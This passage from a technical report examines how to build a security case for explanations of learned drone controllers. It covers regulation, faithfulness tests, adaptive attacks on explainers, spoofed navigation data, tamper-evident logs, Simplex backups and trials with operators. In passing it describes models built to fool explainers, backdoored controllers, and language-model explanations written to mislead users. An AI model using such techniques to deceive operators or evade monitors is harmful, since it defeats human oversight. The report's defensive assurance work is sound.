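| Report on human factors | Draft | 31 December 2026 |
| Report on information security | Draft | 31 December 2026 |
| Report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324 | Draft | 30 June 2027 |

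In August 2025, the group was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but the dates may move again. Separate reports cover security and human factors, so both could again omit a requirement to protect explanations.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closer to naming the attacks described here. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

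Article 13 separately requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output. The Act does not specify whether an explanation counts as output. Article 15 protects explanations if they do. If only the flight command counts, an attack that changes the explanation but not the command could fall outside Article 15, because the drone's performance is unchanged.

These articles apply to drones only indirectly, because the Act puts aircraft in a group of products that are not directly subject to most of its requirements. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. This is the reason for NPA 2025-07. The requirements of Article 15 will apply to drone manufacturers in whatever form the aviation rules eventually give them.

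The Act's main high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to agentliability-eu. Foxxelabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines* reported during the negotiations that Parliament and the Council were converging on these as fixed dates. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the amendments final approval in June 2026. The postponement eases some of the pressure on EASA, but neither date would by itself impose Article 15 on a drone controller, because that depends on when the EU adopts the aviation rules.

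### The United States

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to introduce AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and to draw on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The controllers of He and colleagues and of Dutta and colleagues are learned AI, which is easier to assure because engineers test the same version that flies. The roadmap is a plan for the FAA's own work and does not require manufacturers to explain a controller or to protect the explanation.

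American and European requirements may still end up similar. The FAA was in the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, and the joint standard is intended for use on both sides of the Atlantic. But if the FAA relies on the first issue of that standard, its requirements will have the same omissions on reinforcement learning, security and human factors.

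### Drones outside certification

Many drones never go through the certification process that EASA and the standards bodies are preparing for. In the EU's "open" category, a person can fly a drone of less than 25 kilograms within sight and below 120 metres without prior authorisation. EASA does not allow autonomous drones in this category, but the EU's definition of autonomous operation covers only flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. So a drone that uses a learned controller to steer around trees can stay within the rules if its pilot can take over.

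Many autonomous drones are likely to operate in the "specific" category, which covers riskier flights and usually requires the operator to get an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The authority examines the planned operation, and the drone often needs no type certificate (the formal approval of an aircraft design). The authority could ask how the controller behaves under attack, but without an agreed test it would have to judge the applicant's evidence case by case.

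The American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, similarly allow aircraft under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) to fly without an airworthiness certificate. They place most of the responsibility on the remote pilot, who has to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants an exception.

These civil rules do not cover military drones. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's basic aviation regulation generally excludes military, police, customs and border-control flights. Armed forces can set their own requirements, but civil certification will not produce evidence that their drones meet them. Yet military drones are among the most likely to face an opponent who can counterfeit navigation signals and study a captured copy of the controller at length.

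Regulators have not yet agreed on tests for manipulated explanations, though a security case could supply them. Until regulators agree, a buyer who wants protection against manipulated explanations has to write it into the contract.

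## The evidence a security case for explanations would need

A buyer whose contract requires protection against manipulated explanations needs a way to check that the supplier has delivered it. For such checks, safety engineers use an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. A security case is an assurance case about security. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

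The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for assuring robots and other physical AI systems, recommends that the claim specify the model version, tasks, operating conditions and acceptable risk. For a drone, the claim might be that when version 3 of the controller flies over woodland in daylight at up to 5 metres per second, its explanations help a remote pilot decide when to take over, even if an attacker broadcasts false navigation signals or alters data on the radio link.

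Five smaller claims would support it:

1. When nobody is attacking, the explanation accurately describes the controller.
2. A stated attacker cannot make the explanation misleading.
3. Something independent of the explanation detects false sensor data.
4. The controller, the explainer, the reference sample and the logs are unaltered.
5. The explanation improves the operator's decisions, and does little harm when it is wrong.

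None of the drone studies described so far provides evidence for all five.

### The explanation describes the controller

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that had learned to play Atari games. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further experiments to check them.

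They then tested three typical claims by changing the game itself. Most saliency methods blur or hide pixels, which can produce pictures that never occur in play. Moving an object in the game produces a valid picture, and if the claim is right, the saliency should follow the object.

| Claim suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent aims the ball at gaps in a wall of bricks | Shift the bricks sideways, in some tests with the ball and paddle | The gap's saliency depended on where it was on the screen |
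| The agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | Performance fell by varying amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed |
| The agent notices enemies that come close | Move enemies nearer or further away | Saliency was almost unrelated to distance |

The result for the displayed score is the most worrying for a drone operator because the agent's performance changed while the explanation looked much the same, even though nobody was attacking the explainer. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own.

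Atrey and colleagues recommend wording each claim so that an experiment could refute it. The claim should state which object is salient, what the agent has learned about it and what behaviour follows. A drone developer might claim that the tree's edge has a high score because the controller has learned to find the nearest edge and steer around it. The developer could then move the tree in the simulator and count how often the scores and the turn follow it. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes work poorly on agents with a memory, so a controller like that of Dutta and colleagues would probably need a fresh flight for each change.

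The case must also state what the scores explain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and predictions of the outcome. In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. The first sign points right and the second points left. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes.

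Without the sign, the method assumes that the car turns right with probability 0.5, its average over the two junctions. Either the direction or the distance alone identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1, so each scores 0.25 for the behaviour. Both score zero for the outcome, because the car arrives just as soon whichever way it turns. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Its expected reward is 9 with the sign and 4 without it, so the direction and the distance each score 2.5 for the outcome.

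Attributions for a yaw command explain the drone's behaviour. A high score for a tree means that the tree affected the turn, but not that the turn kept the drone safe. Attributions for the critic's estimate of future reward would explain a prediction, rather than the drone's behaviour or safety.

When an input is unknown, Beechey and colleagues average over the situations that the agent actually meets and that match the known inputs. This avoids the artificial mixtures that let a tampered model detect when an explainer is querying it, but an input the controller ignores can receive credit if it tends to vary with one the controller uses. They extend the theory to continuous commands such as a yaw rate, but give no worked example because estimating how often each situation occurs is difficult.

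Exact Shapley scores are impractical to compute when there are many inputs, so Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate them. The last step of their method divides any shortfall equally among the inputs so that the scores add up to the right total. An auditor therefore cannot take a correct total as evidence that the individual scores are right.

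The usual test of faithfulness, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), is to remove the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as important and measure how much worse the agent performs. Removing the unimportant ones should make little difference. But several different explanations can pass this test. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which studies networks that plan vehicle routes, altering the single highest-scoring stop changed the network's decision in about half of the steps. Three explainers did almost equally well on this test but emphasised different kinds of input. The study also repeated the test on networks with random weights, where the decision changed less often. A drone developer should include the same control, because an explainer that scores as well on an untrained network reveals nothing about what the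 controller learned.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose testing an explanation by taking the inputs it ranks highest, finding recorded cases in which those inputs had similar values, and checking whether the model's outputs in those cases predict its output in the case being explained. The test needs neither altered inputs nor a known correct explanation.

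The toy controller shows how this would work for a drone. With the goal 20 degrees to the left and a close obstacle (p = 0.8), the command is 21.6 degrees per second. Suppose an explanation names the obstacle as the main cause. In recorded moments with the same proximity and bearings between −20 and 20 degrees, the command lies between 21.6 and 26.4, so the obstacle predicts it well. Now suppose a false explanation names the bearing. In recorded moments with a bearing of −20, the command ranges from −12 to 30 depending on the obstacle, so the bearing predicts it poorly. Rawal and colleagues tested their method only on tables of data with yes-or-no outputs. It would suit a short list of readings better than thousands of pixels, for which close matches are rare.

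Another measure is whether the explanation helps somebody predict what the controller will do next. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives explanations of game-playing agents to a language model, which then predicts an agent's decision in a situation the model has not seen. For a drone, the test could compare predictions of the next turn's direction made with and without an explanation.

### The explanation withstands a stated attacker

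The security case has to state what the attacker can access, what they know, how large a change they can make, and how much the yaw rate may vary before it counts as a different command. Testers then need a measure of how much the explanation changed, commonly top-k overlap or rank correlation.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring inputs that stay among the top k:

overlap = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

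Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If dᵢ is the number of places that input i moves, and there are n inputs without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n·(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and −1 means it is reversed. The table applies both measures to two imaginary attacks on an explanation with five inputs.

| | Original rank | Rank after attack A | Rank after attack B |
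|---|---|---|---|
| Left tree | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Right tree | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bearing to the goal | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ground | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sky | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Top-3 overlap | | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 − 48/120 = 0.60 | 1 − 12/120 = 0.90 |

Attack A would mislead a pilot more, because it makes the goal seem to have caused a turn that was due to the left tree. The overlap does not reflect this error at all, yet it falls by a third under Attack B, which only swaps two less important inputs. A security case should therefore report both measures.

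Even together, the two measures can miss a serious change. In the earlier example of a badly chosen reference, the obstacle's score went from 28.8 to 15.3 and the bearing's from −7.2 to +6.3. The order stayed the same, so both measures would show perfect agreement, although the goal now seemed to push the drone in the opposite direction. Testers should also count how many of the top inputs keep their sign. For images, they should add up the scores for each object before ranking, because random noise can reorder the top pixels without visibly changing the map.

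A stable explanation is desirable only if the controller's command has stayed the same. Testers therefore need to report two failure rates: how often the explanation changed substantially while the command did not, and how often the command changed substantially while the explanation still looked normal.

The attacks must be adaptive, which means the testers should know the explainer, any alarm built on it and the measures used in the security case, and should try to defeat all of them together. Bhusal and colleagues' detector for image classifiers looked nearly perfect until they attacked it this way. A certificate that covers the stated attacker can replace the search for attacks, but certificates so far cover only tiny changes to a full depth image.

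A security case also has to convert results for single frames into results for flights. A ten-minute flight at ten commands a second produces 6,000 explanations. If an attack succeeds on only 0.1 per cent of frames, independently of one another, it will produce about six misleading explanations per flight, and only about one flight in 400 will have none. One misleading frame may not matter to a pilot, but three seconds of them just before a collision would. A useful measure is therefore the longest continuous period in which the display was misleading, reported separately for the moments when the pilot should have taken over.

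If testers run 300 independent flights under attack without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That figure applies only to the attacks they used. Nobody in the studies described so far has tested a drone controller's explanations this way, in simulation or in the air.

### Something else detects false sensor data

Consistent false readings produce the same explanation as a normal flight, so the evidence for this claim has to come from a monitor that uses other data, such as a camera that recognises landmarks.

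Testers could feed the drone false positions in a simulator, using a range of drift speeds, then repeat the tests on the real receiver with a transmitter in a shielded room. They should record how many attacks the monitor misses, how many false alarms it raises per hour of flight, and how far off the position is when the alarm comes. If a monitor takes 20 seconds to detect a drift of half a metre per second, the position will be off by 10 metres by then.

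The security case must also state the slowest drift it covers. Park and Yoo's monitor missed most of the slowest drifts, so a single detection rate would have been misleading.

Two monitors are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each misses one attack in ten and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. If both depend on the same satellite receiver, they may miss the same attacks, which would leave the combined miss rate at one in ten. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a component can share design faults, that learned components are especially prone to such faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces this risk. Testers should therefore measure how often the monitors fail together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

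The monitor also has to be connected to the display. If it flags the drone's position as unreliable, the display should warn the pilot that the explanation may rest on false data. Otherwise one window could show an alarm while another shows an explanation based on the wrong position, without a warning.

### The model, explainer, reference sample and logs are unaltered

Standard security tools can support most of this claim. A cryptographic hash gives a file a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes. The auditor calculates fingerprints for the approved controller, the explainer's code and settings, and the reference sample, and signs the list with a secret key. Before take-off, the drone recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature. Version control records who changed each file and when, so an investigator can recover the exact combination that flew.

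Logs need a different method because they grow during the flight. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the previous fingerprint:

hₜ = hash( hₜ₋₁, recordₜ )

If somebody later alters record 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the drone should regularly send the latest fingerprint to the ground. A common type is only 32 bytes long, so even a slow radio link can carry it.

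The log should contain the raw sensor readings, the Kalman filter's residuals, the command, the explanation and the version of each file. If the explainer uses random samples, the log should also contain the random seed. The storage needed is manageable. Depth images from a ten-minute flight take up about 200 megabytes before compression, assuming ten images a second, one byte per value and 32,768 values per image, the size used by Hickling and colleagues.

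To test these protections, a security team would try to replace or edit each item and record how many changes the checks catch before take-off or in the log. A second measure is the share of logged explanations that an auditor can reproduce from the raw readings, allowing for small rounding differences between computers.

The explanation needs protection until it reaches the user's screen. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, consider attackers who intercept a written explanation and change its text before the user sees it. The drone can sign each explanation so that the display can detect such changes. If a language model on the ground rewrites the scores as a sentence, its output needs separate protection.

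Signatures prove that a file is the one the auditor approved, but not that it was free of malicious code at the time. A supplier can sign a controller that contains a backdoor. Hash chains have a similar limit, because a compromised drone can write false records from the start that still form a valid chain.

The test that Rawal and colleagues devised can help when a model is built to mislead explainers. They rebuilt ten of the models that Slack and colleagues had designed to hide their use of race or gender from LIME or SHAP. The test scored truthful explanations above false ones for all ten. Two common measures that query the model with altered inputs failed on three and seven of the ten, respectively, because a model built to fool such queries can also fool measures that rely on them. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, and each named just one feature as most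 important, which makes the task easier than judging a full list of scores. Even so, an auditor of a drone controller should also avoid checking an explainer with a test that shares its weakness.

### The explanation improves the operator's decisions

An explanation could satisfy all the technical claims and still lead people to make worse decisions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few relevant experiments, in which 57 participants checked alerts from a program that looks for attacks on a drone's network and sensors. All had experience with AI or machine learning, but the study did not require experience flying drones.

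The researchers divided the participants evenly into three groups. The first saw only the program's verdict. The second had a dashboard with SHAP scores, graphs of how each reading affects the verdict, examples of changes that would reverse it, and a tool for trying out other values. The third could question a language model that drew on the same explanations. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts before and after using the interface. The researchers had chosen the alerts so that the program was right on 14 and wrong on six, and its stated confidence did not reliably show which ones it got wrong.

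| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong judgement when the program was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right judgement when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but somebody who accepted every verdict would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The dashboard group beat that by four percentage points and the conversation group by one.

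The averages also suggest where the improvement came from. If each participant either accepted or rejected each verdict, the group without explanations rejected about 3.4 of the 14 correct verdicts and 1.8 of the six wrong ones. The dashboard group rejected 1.0 and 1.8, and the conversation group 1.0 and 1.2. On that assumption, explanations led people to reject fewer correct verdicts but did not help them catch more of the program's mistakes, and the conversation seems to have made them catch fewer.

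Participants trusted the conversation and the dashboard about equally (averages of 4.23 and 4.20) and rated the conversation slightly more useful (4.10 against 3.90), although they made slightly worse decisions with it. A satisfaction survey would therefore have favoured the conversation. The published significance tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not establish that the conversation led to worse decisions than the dashboard.

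Nguyen and colleagues tested wrong verdicts but not falsified explanations. Even when the program was wrong, the interface was designed to describe its reasoning accurately. Participants also reviewed alerts after an incident, with no drone to save, and the program they judged was an attack detector, not a flight controller.

Fan and colleagues tested deliberately misleading explanations on questions in subjects such as medicine, business and law. More than 200 people read answers with explanations written by a language model. Some answers were wrong, and their explanations used persuasive techniques such as citations and statistics. When people said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. On difficult questions, they trusted the misleading explanations slightly more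 than the honest ones.

People who relied on their own knowledge did much better. Their trust was 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. A drone pilot who can see the tree clearly has such knowledge, but a pilot supervising several drones from another town may have little to rely on besides the display.

A proper test for drones would combine these two experiments. Qualified operators would watch simulated flights and have only a few seconds to decide whether to take over. Some commands would be safe and others dangerous, and the explanation would be honest, manipulated or absent. The test would mainly measure how often operators decide correctly and how long they take, separately for each combination of command and explanation. The explanation passes if operators do better with honest explanations than with none, and if manipulated explanations worsen their performance by no more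 than an agreed amount. The developer should also compare the results with a simple rule such as never taking over, since Nguyen and colleagues' figures show how easily such a rule can match a person with a sophisticated display.

### Safety evidence or a debugging aid?

Engineers disagree about what an explanation would prove even if it passed all these tests. Some would count it as evidence that the drone is safe. Others would use it only to look for faults, and would rely on independent monitors and a simple backup controller for safety.

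The argument for counting explanations as evidence is that a developer cannot fly the drone past every possible tree. If a well-tested explanation shows that the controller responds to the edges of obstacles and not to shadows, the developer has more reason to expect it to cope with a new wood. Safety standards for road vehicles already allow evidence of this kind. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), all NVIDIA employees, derived 19 criteria from four publications on vehicle safety and machine learning, and assessed which types of explanation could meet them in principle. SHAP met four, partly met six and failed nine. They consider it admissible for setting safety requirements and checking a finished model, but not as the main evidence for identifying hazards or investigating accidents. Those tasks require a chain of cause and effect, and SHAP produces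 a ranked list.

In one of Priyadershi and colleagues' driving examples, a change in brightness moved the planned path by more than 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the causes. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because the scores explained a separate model that predicted how far the path would move, and that model accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation. SHAP might have done better on the driving system itself. A model of causes and effects met 16 of the criteria and failed none, yet it detected only three of the seven kinds of disturbance in the main analysis, so an explanation of the right type can still have the wrong content. Priyadershi and colleagues accept SHAP as a screening tool for choosing what to investigate, but not as the main proof of a cause.

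*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) draws on 15 interviews with experts on AI and certification. It reports that explanations can help developers by revealing biases and failures, but that their effect on certification is expected to be limited because certification needs complete and correct information about a system.

The alternative is a design called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is active. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety; it doesn't have to fly the mission. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have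 already applied the approach to aerospace flight control and spacecraft.

For a drone, the backup could simply brake. At 5 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the drone needs

5² / (2 · 5) + 5 · 0.1 = 3 metres

to stop. The monitor hands over control when the nearest obstacle ahead is closer than that plus a safety margin. An engineer can check this rule by hand and test it on the real drone. It works in the same way whether the learned controller is confused, backdoored or under attack, and no attribution enters the calculation.

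An intruder who can alter the depth images can hide the tree from Simplex's monitor as well as from the controller. A backup that uses satellite positioning to hover in place will drift when the position signal does. The monitor and backup therefore need their own evidence that false sensor data will be caught and that nobody has altered their files. But they are much simpler than a neural network, so this evidence is easier to produce.

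An explanation is weak evidence that a drone controller will be safe in situations nobody has tested. In a new wood, the explanation's accuracy is as uncertain as the controller's behaviour, because the developer has tested neither there. An explanation can point the developer to a fault, such as steering by shadows, but the evidence for that fault comes from changing the shadows and flying again. A tested monitor and brake support the claim that a drone will not hit a tree better than a saliency map does.

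The five claims are still necessary. If the pilot uses explanations to decide when to take over, or an automatic alarm uses them, they affect the flight, so the developer has to provide the full case. Engineers who use explanations only to find faults on the ground need evidence that the explanations describe the controller and that nobody has tampered with the software, but they don't need a trial with pilots. An accident investigator needs the same evidence as these engineers and an independent record of where the drone was.
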